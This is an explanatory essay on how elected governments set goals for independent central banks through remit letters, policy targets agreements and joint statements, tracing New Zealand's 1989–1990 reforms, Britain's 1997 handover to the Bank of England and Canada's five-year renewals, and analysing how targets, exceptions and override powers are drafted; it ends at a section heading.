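# Remit letters and policy targets agreements: how elected governments set goals for independent expert bodies

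## What these documents are and where they came from

A remit letter is a published letter in which a minister tells an independent public body what its legal objective is to mean in practice. A policy targets agreement serves the same purpose, but the minister negotiates it with the head of the body and both sign it. Central banks are the usual example. Parliament passes a statute that gives the bank a broad objective, such as price stability, and the finance minister sets a numerical target for it, such as inflation of 2.5 per cent a year. The bank's specialists decide how to meet the target. Because the target is public, anyone can use the official price statistics to check whether the bank has met it.

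A central bank under this arrangement is an expert body, meaning a public body whose appointed specialists make decisions without ministers approving each one. People commonly call such a body "independent", a word that covers two freedoms the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished in 1994. Goal independence is the freedom to choose the target, and instrument independence, which British official documents call "operational independence", is the freedom to choose how to reach it. The Bank of England had neither before May 1997, because the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set both the inflation target and the interest rate. The American Federal Reserve and the German Bundesbank had long had a broad independence, which Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025) contrasts with the narrower kind that New Zealand invented for its central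 bank. New Zealand gave the bank's experts full control of the means but only a share in choosing the goal.

### New Zealand, 1984 to 1990

Consumer prices in New Zealand rose by around 10 to 15 per cent a year from the early 1970s, according to *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018). A 1973 amendment required the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, to "give effect to the monetary policy of the Government", so it had no legal means of resisting these price rises. Governments sometimes tightened policy, but they backed off once output and jobs began to suffer.

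Don Brash, Governor of the Reserve Bank from 1988 to 2002, gives the best-known case. According to Brash (2008), in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*, in 1981 the Bank repeatedly warned the finance minister in confidence that inflationary pressure was building. The minister, Robert Muldoon, was also Prime Minister and faced an election late that year. He left policy loose, won narrowly, and in 1982 imposed controls on prices, wages, dividends and rents. Brash had stood for Muldoon's party in 1981, so partisan bias against Muldoon is unlikely to explain his account.

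Labour won the election of July 1984. Its finance minister, Roger Douglas, told the Reserve Bank to bring inflation down and stayed out of its daily decisions, but this was only his practice, and a successor could abandon it. In 1986 he asked officials for a law that would last. Te Ara's *Legislating for independence* records that he wanted to "Muldoon-proof" the Bank.

The officials then had to decide what the Bank would be accountable for. New Zealand was reorganising its whole public sector at the time on the principle that managers should have the authority to manage and answer for their "outputs", the measurable products or services of their agencies. According to a Reserve Bank speech in BIS Review (2000), the design owed far more to Harvard Business School than to the monetarist economists of Chicago. A central bank's output was hard to define. One candidate was the quantity of money.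 Several large countries had tried monetary targeting, in which the central bank announces how fast the money supply will grow and expects prices to follow. The results were mixed, and some central banks met their money targets but still had inflation.

New Zealand never adopted a money supply target, though summaries of this history sometimes suggest that it tried one and failed. Officials considered targeting the monetary base, roughly the money that the central bank itself creates, but dropped the idea before it became policy. In *Mr Sherwin discusses the origins of New Zealand's inflation targeting regime* (1999), Murray Sherwin, then a Deputy Governor of the Reserve Bank, explains that nobody could identify a stable relationship between the monetary base and the price stability that ministers wanted. Officials settled on what he calls a hybrid, in which the Bank would answer for the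 judgements it made in pursuit of low inflation. People cared about inflation itself, but the Bank could influence it only indirectly and after a delay.

Few in the Bank were pressing for an inflation target. Silverstone (2014), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, reports that in March 1987 two researchers at the Bank asked about 25 of its economists whether it should have an explicit desired path for inflation, either published or internal. Twelve replied, seven in favour and five against. So few replies are weak evidence, but they fit the other accounts, in which the minister pushed for the target.

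By early 1988 inflation was falling into single figures, and Douglas feared that the public would expect him to settle for 5 to 7 per cent. On 1 April he said in a television interview that policy would aim for "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent" over the next couple of years. Sherwin says the remark surprised the Reserve Bank as much as anybody. The Bank's staff then raised the top of the range to 2 per cent because the consumer price index overstated inflation. Michael Reddell, who ran the Bank's monetary policy unit, recalled that the range emerged "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off". The deadline was set just as casually. Brash had proposed the year to March 1993, but the finance minister asked whether the end of 1992 was feasible, because he liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92". The ambition thus came from a politician, and the Bank's experts corrected it for the flaw in the index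 and advised on whether the date was realistic.

The statute took longer and caused more quarrels. The Reserve Bank wanted the law itself to require price stability and the Bank's board to be responsible for delivering it. The Treasury tended to see the Bank as another state enterprise, like the railways, and insisted on political oversight. Te Ara mentions the threat of a punch-up between the two sets of officials. The compromise was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989. Section 8 made it the Bank's primary function to direct monetary policy towards "achieving and maintaining stability in the general level of prices". Section 9 required the minister, before appointing or reappointing a Governor, to agree with that person on policy targets for the coming term. Ten of the 23 submissions to the parliamentary committee raised concerns about giving monetary policy a single objective. Muldoon,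 who would certainly have voted against the Act, was in hospital, and it passed without a dissenting vote.

The objective in section 8 had precedents. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Implementing price stability in the twentieth century* describes the Act as the first anywhere to make stable prices a central bank's primary function. But Sherwin points out that a British adviser, Sir Otto Niemeyer, had recommended something very similar for New Zealand in 1931 and had borrowed the wording from the statutes of the Bank of Estonia. New Zealand added the second document, which contained the numerical target.

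David Caygill, who had succeeded Douglas as finance minister, and Brash signed the first policy targets agreement on 2 March 1990. Many people date it to 1989, but that is the year of the Act, which Parliament passed in December 1989 and which came into force in February 1990. (Sherwin dates inflation targeting as a practice from Douglas's interview in April 1988.) The text of the agreement fills most of a page of the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), and the signatures are overleaf in the New Zealand Gazette's *Legislative and Judicial Notices* (1990). The agreement commits the Bank to an annual inflation rate of 0 to 2 per cent by the year ending December 1992, and to holding that rate until Brash's term ended on 31 August 1993. It also has clauses on measurement and on the shocks that would reopen the target.

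The agreement leaves the choice of instrument to the Bank. At the time, the Reserve Bank set no official interest rate. Instead, it controlled the quantity of settlement cash, the money that commercial banks use to pay one another. Brash recalls that the Bank seldom had to change that quantity, because a public warning was usually enough to move the markets. In 1999 the Bank replaced this method with an overnight interest rate, the Official Cash Rate. The switch required no significant change to the 1989 Act, which suggests that the Bank's instrument independence was real.

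The government also had real control over the goal. New Zealand changed its government in late 1990, and that December the new minister and Brash signed a second agreement, which extended the deadline for reaching 0 to 2 per cent by a year. It replaced the first agreement after nine months, although that agreement was meant to run for three and a half years. The New Zealand Gazette's *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991) contains the text of the second agreement.

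### The United Kingdom, 1997

Britain had had an inflation target since October 1992, but ministers still set interest rates. On 6 May 1997, four days after becoming Chancellor in the new Labour government, Gordon Brown raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point and announced that he was handing the power to set them to the Bank of England. In HM Treasury's *Statement by the Chancellor on the central economic objectives of the new government* (1997), he said he wanted to remove the suspicion that party politics influenced interest rates, a suspicion he partly blamed for Britain's higher long-term borrowing costs. He argued that the government, not the Bank, must set the target because the government is responsible to the public for the objectives of economic policy.

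HM Treasury's *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997), from Brown to Eddie George, the Governor of the Bank of England, sets out the terms. (The Bank's reprint is dated 6 May, but Brown said that day that he had sent the letter the day before.) The Bank's first duty would be price stability, as defined by the government's inflation target. Subject to that, the Bank would also support the government's wider economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. A new Monetary Policy Committee would set interest rates by majority vote. Its nine members would be the Governor, two Deputy Governors, two members appointed by the Governor and four outside experts appointed by the Chancellor. In extreme circumstances the government could instruct the Bank on interest rates for a limited period, but only with Parliament's approval.

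George took the letter to the Bank's governing body, the Court of Directors, on 7 May. The minute, in the Bank of England's *A Court of Directors at the Bank* (1997), opens with the Governor wishing members a happy Independence Day. He told them that he had gone to see Brown on the Monday morning expecting to discuss interim arrangements, and that the offer of immediate independence had taken him a little while to absorb. Some newspapers on 7 May had complained that the Bank would not be properly independent because it could not set its own target. George disagreed, though he was not a neutral judge, since the scheme had just enlarged his powers. He thought the proposals were exactly right to treat setting the target as a political responsibility and implementing it as the technical part of the arrangement.

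Members of the Court questioned the scheme more closely than the newspapers had. Sir David Scholey asked whether a government in open conflict with the Bank could simply override it. George answered that anybody could judge the Bank's performance by the inflation figures, and that a government would find it hard to step in while those were satisfactory. The government could reset the target in the Budget, but he did not expect it to. On his account, the published number protects the experts as well as binding them. Another member, Mrs Heaton, raised a concern that George found harder to answer. She said that short terms of office would let a new government change the committee's membership quickly, and that the Bank would be less independent to that extent. George replied that he had argued for four years; Brown had first wanted two, and the term in the letter is three. Appointments are a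 weak point in the separation of goals from means, because a minister who may not set the interest rate can still choose some of the people who vote on it.

Five weeks later, on 12 June, Brown told the House of Commons that he had written to the Governor that day to set out the Bank's remit. The inflation target was 2.5 per cent, measured by the retail price index without mortgage interest payments. The Governor would have to write an open letter to the Chancellor if inflation was more than one percentage point above or below the target. The Bank of England (1997) explained in its August bulletin that the previous target had been "2.5% or less", which the Treasury thought confusing because it set a ceiling but no floor.

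The opposition attacked the change at once. Hansard (1997) records Malcolm Bruce, a Liberal Democrat, accusing Brown of abandoning the "or less" in his own manifesto and beginning to relax the fight against inflation. Kenneth Clarke, Brown's Conservative predecessor, called the change a loosening and accused him of making policy on the hoof. Brown replied that the Conservatives had met their own target in only 11 months out of 55. The argument was about how much inflation the country should aim for, and an elected minister had to answer it in Parliament.

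New Zealand passed its statute first and then made the agreement under it, whereas Britain reached the same arrangement by starting with the letter and the remit. The Bank and the Treasury worked as if the law were already in place until Parliament passed the Bank of England Act 1998. British reformers had studied the New Zealand model closely, and Te Ara describes their version as less radical.

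### Why a government would give the means away

A government that controls interest rates is tempted to promise low inflation and then, once firms and workers have set prices and wages based on that promise, to loosen policy for a quick gain in output and votes. McDermott and Williams describe how people come to expect this and build higher inflation into their prices and wage demands, leaving the country with more inflation and possibly more unemployment. Officials who do not face an election have less reason to do this, while ministers, whom voters can remove, still choose the target.

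| | New Zealand: policy targets agreement, 2 March 1990 | United Kingdom: remit letter, 12 June 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | David Caygill, Minister of Finance, and Donald Brash, Governor of the Reserve Bank | Gordon Brown, Chancellor of the Exchequer, writing to the Governor of the Bank of England |
| Target | Annual consumer price inflation of 0 to 2 per cent by the year ending December 1992 | Retail price inflation, excluding mortgage interest payments, of 2.5 per cent |
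| Instrument left to the experts | The agreement names none; the Bank used the quantity of settlement cash until 1999 | Short-term interest rates |
| Duration | To the end of the Governor's term on 31 August 1993; a second agreement replaced it in December 1990 | Confirmed in each Budget; the Treasury expected the same target to last at least until the end of the Parliament |

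## Deciding who sets the goal, in what legal form and for how long

### What the statute fixes

A government that gives an expert body a public goal has to decide how much of the goal to write into statute and how much to leave to a document that ministers can change without new legislation. One option is to write none of it into statute, which is how the Bank of England worked for three centuries. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, trace the Bank's purpose to a charter of 1694, which gave the vague aim of promoting "the publick Good and Benefit of our People". The Act that nationalised the Bank in 1946 added nothing more precise. Senior officials at the Bank liked this because they could adjust its role by agreement with the government of the day, and they feared that a legal objective would restrict them. But outsiders had no stated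 objective against which to judge them.

The UK's *Bank of England Act 1998* put the two ranked objectives from Brown's letter of May 1997 into law, but it contains no inflation figure. According to HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*, the Treasury must define price stability and state the government's economic policy at least once every 12 months. The Chancellor does this in the remit letter.

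The 1998 Act also narrowed the Treasury's power, held since 1946, to give the Bank directions. Section 10 added the words "except in relation to monetary policy". This clause matters as much as the objectives, because without it a Chancellor could have set a target in the remit letter and then told the Bank which interest rate to choose.

New Zealand's current law puts tighter limits on the document itself. Section 123 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* (2021) requires the minister's remit to contain "operational objectives" for the Reserve Bank's Monetary Policy Committee. The minister may set targets, define terms and list matters that the committee must take into account, but none of this may be inconsistent with the statutory objective of price stability. Under section 117, the committee decides how to meet the operational objectives.

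Numerical targets belong in the remit or agreement rather than in legislation because governments revise them more often than they revise the purpose behind them. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*, the original inflation target of 0 to 2 per cent became 0 to 3 per cent in 1996 and 1 to 3 per cent in 2002, and from 2012 the agreement explicitly focused on the 2 per cent midpoint. Parliament left the objective in the 1989 Act unchanged during these revisions. Changing the objective took legislation, in 2018 and again in 2023. The division was not strict, since in 2018 the minister and the Governor added employment to their agreement shortly before Parliament added it to the Act.

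### Who sets the goal

From 1990 to 2019 New Zealand set the Reserve Bank's policy targets through a negotiated agreement, which section 9 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* required before each Governor's appointment. The best reason for negotiating is that the person who will answer for the result has to accept the target first. A candidate who thinks the target impossible can turn down the job, and a Governor who has signed the agreement cannot easily complain later that the target was unreasonable. Section 11 made it the Governor's duty to keep the Bank's actions consistent with the targets.

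The weakness of a negotiated agreement is that the two sides may not bargain as equals. The minister is filling a post that the candidate presumably wants, and they can settle the terms in private, so outsiders cannot tell who chose the target or what either side gave up. In New Zealand the government initiated both changes to the inflation target range, in 1996 and 2002, which suggests that ministers usually led. A sitting Governor had a stronger position because any mid-term change needed both signatures. A new minister who wanted a different target had to persuade the Governor, wait for the term to end or use the override power.

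A minister's letter needs nobody else's consent. Britain has used one since 1997. The strongest argument for a letter is that one elected person visibly chooses the goal and has to defend it, as Brown did in the Commons in June 1997. New Zealand replaced its agreement with a minister's remit on 1 April 2019, when it moved monetary policy from the Governor alone to a committee. A personal agreement was then much less useful, because the Governor could no longer promise what a majority of the committee would do.

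Ministers can often change a letter too easily. Under the 2021 Act the minister can issue a remit at any time, with or without advice from the Reserve Bank. In early 2021, the government used similar powers to amend the remit in response to rising house prices, requiring the committee to assess how its decisions affected housing policy. A committee that receives a letter cannot veto such a clause, though a Governor negotiating an agreement could have refused to sign it.

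In Canada, the government and the central bank set the inflation target in a joint statement, which they renew every five years. They announced the latest renewal on 5 November 2026. Lord (2026) reports in *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* that they kept the target of 2 per cent, the midpoint of a 1 to 3 per cent range. Either side might have been tempted to ask for an easier target, because inflation had reached 3.1 per cent in September, just above the range, and on 28 October the Bank had raised its interest rate for the first time in more than three years.

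The strongest reason for a joint statement is that neither party can disown the goal. In the previous statement (Bank of Canada, 2021), the government and the Bank acknowledged the limits of monetary policy and accepted joint responsibility for achieving the inflation target and promoting maximum sustainable employment. A government that has signed this will find it harder to blame the central bank alone when prices rise. But voters may also be less able to tell who is responsible, because each signatory can blame the other.

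A joint statement can also let the experts lead on a question that belongs to elected politicians. CP24's *Bank of Canada governor will not review 2% inflation target next year* (2025) reports that the Bank's Governor, Tiff Macklem, said in a speech in Mexico City in August 2025 that the coming review would not consider the 2 per cent target. The formal decision was still 14 months away. Macklem may well have known that ministers agreed with him, and he had a serious argument, that the target had anchored people's inflation expectations. Even so, the public heard from an unelected official that the main question was closed.

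In the euro area and the United States, the experts chose the numerical inflation target themselves. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made price stability the primary objective of the European Central Bank (ECB) but gave no number. In 1998 the ECB's Governing Council defined price stability as inflation below 2 per cent, and in 2021 it changed this to a target of 2 per cent. The Federal Reserve's policy committee announced its own 2 per cent goal in January 2012, under a statute that requires it to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment. These bodies have some goal independence as well as instrument independence, though legislators fixed the broad objectives.

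The strongest argument for this arrangement is that no minister can raise the target before an election. The euro area also has a practical reason for it, since no single finance minister could sign a letter for all the member countries. The drawback is that unelected officials decide how much inflation the public should live with and can revise the standard by which the public judges them. They also have little political guidance on their secondary aims. Salib and Ghazaleh cite a 2021 report by Nik de Boer and Jens van 't Klooster on the ECB's "neglected secondary mandate", and note that some critics think the ECB would benefit from something like the British remit letter.

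### How long the goal lasts

The goal has to last long enough for people to rely on it. A firm that signs a three-year wage deal or a family that takes out a mortgage is relying partly on a guess about future inflation, and a target that might change next spring is little help in making that guess. But if no government could change the target for many years, voters would be unable to correct a mistake.

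Britain's yearly remit gives ministers the most control. A new Chancellor has to adopt the target or change it within about a year, and so cannot keep treating it as a predecessor's choice. Salib and Ghazaleh, who work at the Bank of England and so are judging their employer's framework, call the letter a critical factor in the framework's success. They quote Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor of the Bank, who wrote that it allows "slow-motion learning". The danger is that each letter also gives a Chancellor a chance to tinker with the target. In 1997 the Treasury said it expected the target to last the Parliament, which let the public plan further ahead than the law required.

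Canada's agreement lasts five years, and the Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework* gives the new term as January 2027 to December 2031. Canada must hold a federal election at least every five years, so the agreement will outlast the present parliament, and a new government could take office with years of its predecessor's target still to run. But the fixed renewal date also lets the Bank plan its research. Before the 2026 renewal, its economists studied how to respond to more frequent supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation, and how housing costs feed into prices. A yearly cycle would leave no time for such work between letters.

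The Reserve Bank of New Zealand must review its remit at least every five years, but the minister can change it without waiting for a review. In practice, it changed often. The first remit took effect in April 2019, the government amended it in early 2021, and the minister issued a new one in June 2023. That version lasted about six months, because the government changed and another remit came into force on 20 December 2023.

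The Governor's appointment set the timing of the earlier New Zealand agreements, which was useful because a minister could not fill the post without first putting a target in writing. Brash was already Governor when the 1989 Act came into force on 1 February 1990, so Parliament gave him and the minister 30 days to agree on targets, and they signed on the twenty-ninth day. The government could also remove a Governor whose performance in pursuing the target was inadequate.

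But a Governor's term is not timed to elections or to new evidence about inflation. The New Zealand Parliament allowed for this in section 9(4), which let the minister and the Governor change the targets at any time if both agreed. They used this power for the second agreement, in December 1990, as the New Zealand Gazette shows. New Zealand had 13 agreements between 1990 and 2018 but only four permanent Governors, so new appointments account for only some of them. Others followed a change of government, minister or economic circumstances. Tying the agreement to a Governor's appointment therefore ensured that each term had a target, but the target could change before the term ended.

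How long a goal should last depends on how sure the government is that it has stated the goal correctly. A yearly letter suits a new or uncertain goal because ministers can correct errors soon after they appear. Once people rely on a figure, the case for a five-year term is stronger, provided the government can reopen it early and must give its reasons publicly.

### Advice, consultation and publication

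The expert body usually knows more than the minister about what is achievable, so it should give advice before the minister decides. New Zealand followed this order in its first remit review, in 2022 and 2023. The Reserve Bank did its own research and analysis, ran surveys and workshops, and held two public consultations. It then advised the minister, who took the advice into account in the remit of June 2023. The review largely endorsed the existing framework and proposed changes to make it clearer.

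The review did lead to one useful change. The minister moved the passage on house prices from the remit to the committee's charter, a separate document with rules on how the committee makes and reports its decisions. The committee still had to report on house prices, but they were no longer among its objectives. Ministers often want an expert body to pay attention to something without making it a target, and a second document lets them do that.

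The review calls for caution because the Reserve Bank was assessing a framework that it operated, and might be expected to find it broadly sound. The review also did not settle whether employment should be an objective alongside inflation, which was the most contested point. The new government removed employment from the objectives by an Act that December. The Reserve Bank describes this as consistent with views expressed in its review, but the change came only after an election.

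Canada also consulted the public. The Bank of Canada's *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework* reports that inflation stayed around 2 per cent for the 25 years before the pandemic, which then tested the framework as nothing had before. The Bank found strong support for the 2 per cent target, according to CP24's *Public support is strong for 2% inflation target, Bank of Canada says* (2026). This support probably helps the target last. But Macklem had already ruled out changing the figure, so the consultation could do more to inform people's views of the target and the Bank's methods than to change the number. Governments that consult the public should say which questions are still open.

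Publication is the simplest step and perhaps the most important. The 1989 Act required the minister to put the targets in writing, publish them in the Gazette (the government's official journal) and lay a copy before the House of Representatives as soon as practicable. The Governor had to present them at the next meeting of the Bank's board. These rules prevented a minister from privately agreeing a softer target while the public knew only the old one.

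Laying a document before a legislature gives members a chance to object but does not require their approval. New Zealand's parliament votes on the statutory objective and leaves the minister to set the figure. In Britain the Chancellor likewise issues the yearly letter, and Salib and Ghazaleh report that some people have called for more parliamentary oversight of it. Requiring a vote on every letter would give it more democratic authority, but it would also slow small corrections and could make the target the subject of a yearly party dispute, which is part of what these governments hoped to avoid. A milder remedy would be a committee hearing before the minister signs, where the minister would have to explain the choice while there was still time to change it.

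### A separate power to override

In an emergency, a government may believe that the expert body's usual goal is wrong. If the law gives ministers no way to act on that belief, they will be tempted to misuse the goal document, for example by rewriting the remit just before an interest rate decision. New Zealand and Britain therefore created a separate override power that ministers can use only publicly and for a limited time.

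Section 12 of New Zealand's 1989 Act let the government replace price stability with another economic objective for up to 12 months through an Order in Council, which the Governor-General makes on a minister's advice. The minister had to publish the order in the Gazette and lay it before the House. The existing targets then lapsed, and the minister and the Governor had 30 days to set new ones. The government could extend the order by up to 12 months at a time. The order changed only the objective, and the Bank still decided how to pursue it.

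Britain's override is shorter and harder to use than New Zealand's, but it reaches further. Section 19 of the UK Parliament's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) allows the Treasury to give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury must consult the Governor first. The order containing the directions lapses after 28 days, not counting long adjournments, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and it ends after three months in any case. While the order is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives have no effect. Because the directions concern monetary policy itself, the Treasury could presumably dictate an interest rate, which New Zealand's ministers could not do under section 12.

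New Zealand's rules on the exchange rate show how an override protects the goal document. The 1989 Act allowed the minister to order the Bank to buy or sell foreign currency, which could hinder its efforts to control inflation. If the Governor thought an order would prevent the Bank from meeting its targets but was still compatible with price stability, he could give the minister written notice. The Bank then no longer had to meet the old targets, and the two had a month to agree on new ones. If the Governor thought the order conflicted with price stability itself, he could refuse to carry it out. The minister could then insist only by obtaining a section 12 order and publishing it. Parliament kept these steps in the 2021 Act, but the Bank now needs the committee's approval before it gives notice.

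Without a visible procedure, the public may be unable to tell when ministers have intervened in monetary policy, as happened under earlier New Zealand law. For decades before 1989, either the minister or Parliament had a general power to direct the Reserve Bank. Nobody ever formally used it, because the possibility of a direction, together with ministers' control over the Bank's instruments, was enough to keep the government in charge of monetary policy.

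No British government has used the override power in section 19, and no New Zealand government had used the one in section 12 by 2012. This is weak evidence that the powers deter interference, since ministers may have had easier means of influence, such as appointments. An override power also cannot stop a minister from reissuing a remit at an awkward moment. To prevent this, the statute has to confine the remit to general objectives, and the minister has to publish every change.

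| Form | Example | Strongest reason for it | Typical failure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated agreement | New Zealand, 1990 to 2019 | The person who must meet the target has accepted it | Private and possibly unequal bargaining; the promise rests on one person | The Governor's term, unless both parties agree to a change |
| Minister's letter | United Kingdom since 1997; New Zealand since 2019 | One elected person chooses the goal and answers for it | The minister can add concerns or change the text too easily | United Kingdom: restated at least yearly. New Zealand: open-ended, with a review at least every five years |
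| Joint statement | Canada, renewed on 5 November 2026 | Neither the government nor the bank can disown the goal | Blurred responsibility; the experts may close questions before ministers decide | Five years |
| Target set by the experts | European Central Bank; Federal Reserve | Ministers cannot loosen the target before an election | Unelected officials choose the standard by which the public judges them | Until the experts revise it |

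## Writing the target: measure, number, time limit, exceptions and duty to explain

Once a government has settled who sets the goal, the drafters have to write it in words that outsiders can check. They need an operational target, the measurable figure that stands for the statute's broad objective. They also have to choose a price index, set a date, and decide which events excuse a miss and what the central bank must do after one. David Caygill and Don Brash covered most of this on a single page in March 1990, and their agreement still illustrates these choices well.

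### The first New Zealand agreement, clause by clause

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Policy Targets Agreement* (1990), published in the New Zealand Gazette, begins with the inflation range of 0 to 2 per cent and the deadline of December 1992. It also required the Reserve Bank to reduce inflation steadily over the whole period rather than leave the work to the last few months. When Brash's term ended in August 1993, conditions had to be "consistent with the maintenance of sustained price stability thereafter". This last requirement guarded against a Governor who met the target on his last day by means that left higher inflation to his successor, but it is much harder to check than the range because it depends on a forecast.

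The second clause required the Bank to publish a projected path for inflation over the next five years in each of its policy statements. Christainsen (1997), in *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets*, reports that the Bank put the delay between a change in policy and its effect on inflation at 6 to 18 months or even longer. By the time a mistake shows up in the official figures, the Bank can therefore do little about inflation over the next half-year. A published path lets outsiders object sooner. Five years was ambitious, because the Bank's quarterly forecasts in the mid-1990s ran only three years ahead. The last two years of a path were presumably closer to a statement of intent than to a prediction.

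In the third clause, Caygill and Brash chose the All Groups Consumers Price Index (CPI) for the target but described it as "not an entirely suitable measure". It included the purchase price of houses and the cost of mortgages, which was unusual among developed countries. The mortgage component was awkward for a central bank because raising interest rates to bring inflation down also raises mortgage payments, which at first pushes the index up.

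They kept the CPI "for practical purposes" and ordered the Bank to build a second index that would replace the CPI's housing costs with imputed rents, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. The Bank had to publish this index every quarter and make sure "reputable external sources" could verify the calculation. The safeguard was sensible because the Bank could use a gap between the two indices as an excuse for missing its target.

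The fourth clause lists the events that would reopen the target. A renegotiation clause names these events in advance so that neither side can invent an excuse after a bad year. The list covers changes in the goods and services tax (GST), New Zealand's general sales tax, and in other indirect taxes such as excise duties. It also covers the terms of trade, which are the prices a country gets for its exports compared with those it pays for its imports.

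| Event | Size of change needed | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The CPI and the Bank's second index diverge | At least half a percentage point in 1992 or 1993 | The Bank notifies the minister, and the Governor may choose to renegotiate within 30 days |
| GST or another indirect tax changes | For GST, any change with a direct effect on 1992 or 1993 inflation; for other taxes, generally an effect on prices of at least half a point within a year | The Bank sends the minister a written estimate; new targets follow within 30 days if necessary |
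| Export or import prices change | A "significant" direct effect on 1992 or 1993 inflation | The Bank sends a written estimate; new targets follow within 30 days |
| A natural disaster, livestock disease or similar crisis occurs | A "significant" effect on the price level | As for export and import prices |

Caygill and Brash used a number only where officials could calculate one with some confidence. The direct effect of a tax rise follows fairly closely from the new rate and the weight of the taxed goods in the index. The effect of an earthquake is harder to calculate, so for disasters and trade shocks they wrote "significant" and relied on the Bank's estimate. This is a weakness in the agreement, because the Bank benefited from the exceptions it was measuring, and the requirement for outside verification applied only to the second index. A government copying the clause could have its statistics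 office make the estimates instead.

The exception for a tax or trade shock covered only its direct effect on prices. If petrol duty rose, the Bank could accept the resulting rise in petrol prices. But it had to prevent second-round effects, in which workers won higher pay to cover their petrol bills and firms raised prices to cover the pay. Caygill and Brash also ruled out renegotiation for any domestic shock outside the list, and named rises in wages and profit margins in particular. Unions and employers would have had less reason to avoid a large pay settlement if they knew it could lead to a softer target.

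### A worked example

Suppose that in 1992 the government raises excise duties, which adds 0.9 percentage points directly to consumer prices, and measured inflation for the year is 2.7 per cent. That is 0.7 points above the Bank's target range of 0 to 2 per cent. Because the direct effect is more than half a point, the Bank sends the minister its estimate and the two set new targets within 30 days. If they allow for the whole direct effect, the range for the year becomes 0.9 to 2.9 per cent, which includes the measured rate.

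Now suppose that unions respond to the higher duties by winning larger pay rises, firms pass these on, and measured inflation reaches 3.2 per cent. The exception still covers only 0.9 points, which leaves 2.3 per cent, so the Bank has missed its target by 0.3 points. The exception also lasts only 12 months, because an annual inflation rate compares today's prices with those of a year ago, and a single rise in duty then drops out of the figure. If inflation were still 2.7 per cent a year later, with no new shock, the Bank would have missed its target by the full 0.7 points above the range.

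The rule applies to tax cuts as well. If a cut took 0.9 percentage points off inflation and the measured rate were 1.5 per cent, the Bank would seem to be comfortably on target, but it could not take credit for the reduction, because inflation would have been 2.4 per cent without the cut.

Under the half-point mark, a small tax change can cause the Bank to miss its target. If a rise in duty adds 0.4 points to inflation that would otherwise have been 1.8 per cent, the measured figure is 2.2 per cent. Because 0.4 points would not normally count as a material change, the Bank has missed its target, although it has done exactly as well as in the first case. It is also unclear whether two duty rises in the same year, each adding 0.4 points, would count together. Deducting every direct effect, however small, would solve both problems, but the minister and the Bank would then have to agree on the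 effect of every minor tax change.

### How New Zealand redrafted the target

The second agreement gave the Bank until the end of 1993, but inflation fell below 2 per cent during 1992. Keeping it there was harder. According to Christainsen, the Bank worked to "underlying" inflation, which leaves out the effects of shocks covered by the agreement's exceptions, so it routinely did the subtraction in the example above. Underlying inflation rose above 2 per cent in the year to June 1995 and again in the years to June, September and December 1996. On the figures Christainsen had, it never exceeded the limit by more than 0.3 points.

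The Bank did not foresee the first of these misses. In March 1994 it forecast underlying inflation of 0.9 per cent for the year to June 1995, and the outcome was 2.2 per cent. Its forecasts for six quarters ahead were wrong by an average of half a percentage point. If such errors follow a normal distribution, a bank that aims for the middle of its target range will miss a two-point range about one time in nine and a three-point range about one time in sixty. This is a reasonable argument for a wider range, but it assumes that inflation is as likely to come out above the forecast as below it. In 12 of the 13 forecasts that Christainsen lists, inflation was higher than the Bank expected, and a wider range would not correct that bias.

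The minister and the Governor widened the range to 0 to 3 per cent in December 1996 for a political reason. Over two years of tight monetary policy, the New Zealand dollar had risen by 15 per cent, which hurt exporters. A new party, New Zealand First, campaigned on protecting exporters, and the governing National Party needed its support after the 1996 election. The two parties put the wider range into their coalition agreement. Christainsen reports that most people in New Zealand thought the changes largely cosmetic.

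The 1996 text, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Policy Targets Agreement*, also treats exceptions differently from the 1990 one. It adds government levies and interest-rate movements that distort the CPI to the list of shocks, but the listed shocks no longer reopen the target. The signatories accepted that inflation could leave the range after such a shock, and required the Bank to publish its estimate of the direct effect and explain how it would keep that effect temporary. Only a change in the Bank's policy instruments could now lead to renegotiation under the agreement's own terms.

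Two other clauses became simpler. Brash and Bill Birch, the finance minister, chose the CPI because the public followed it more closely than any other index, and they dropped the earlier doubts about it. They also replaced the projected five-year path with a statement of how the Bank would keep prices stable over five years, a promise it was better able to fulfil.

The range became 1 to 3 per cent in September 2002, when Michael Cullen was finance minister and Alan Bollard was about to become Governor. The agreement, which Scoop's *New Reserve Bank Policy Targets Agreement* reproduces, requires the Bank to keep inflation in that range "on average over the medium term". Under the 1996 wording, one annual figure could show that inflation was outside the range, whereas the 2002 test was an average over an undefined period. The Bank could therefore let a temporary shock pass without cutting output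 to offset it, but failure became harder to prove.

Cullen and Bollard gave no reason in the agreement for raising the floor from 0 to 1 per cent. One argument for a higher floor already familiar in New Zealand, made by the economist Simon Chapple in 1996, was that employers find it very hard to cut money wages. Some inflation lets a struggling industry hold money wages steady while their real value falls, which may save jobs. According to Christainsen, Brash disagreed because firms could lower labour costs in other ways, such as by cutting overtime rates or redefining jobs as people left.

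In 2012 the finance minister and the next Governor kept the range and added a focus on the 2 per cent midpoint. With only a range, people know which outcomes are acceptable but not which one the Bank is aiming for. The Bank could have met the 2002 target with inflation of 2.9 per cent every year, and people negotiating wages would have learned to expect nearly 3 per cent. Naming the midpoint gives them a single figure to plan around.

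### Britain's point target

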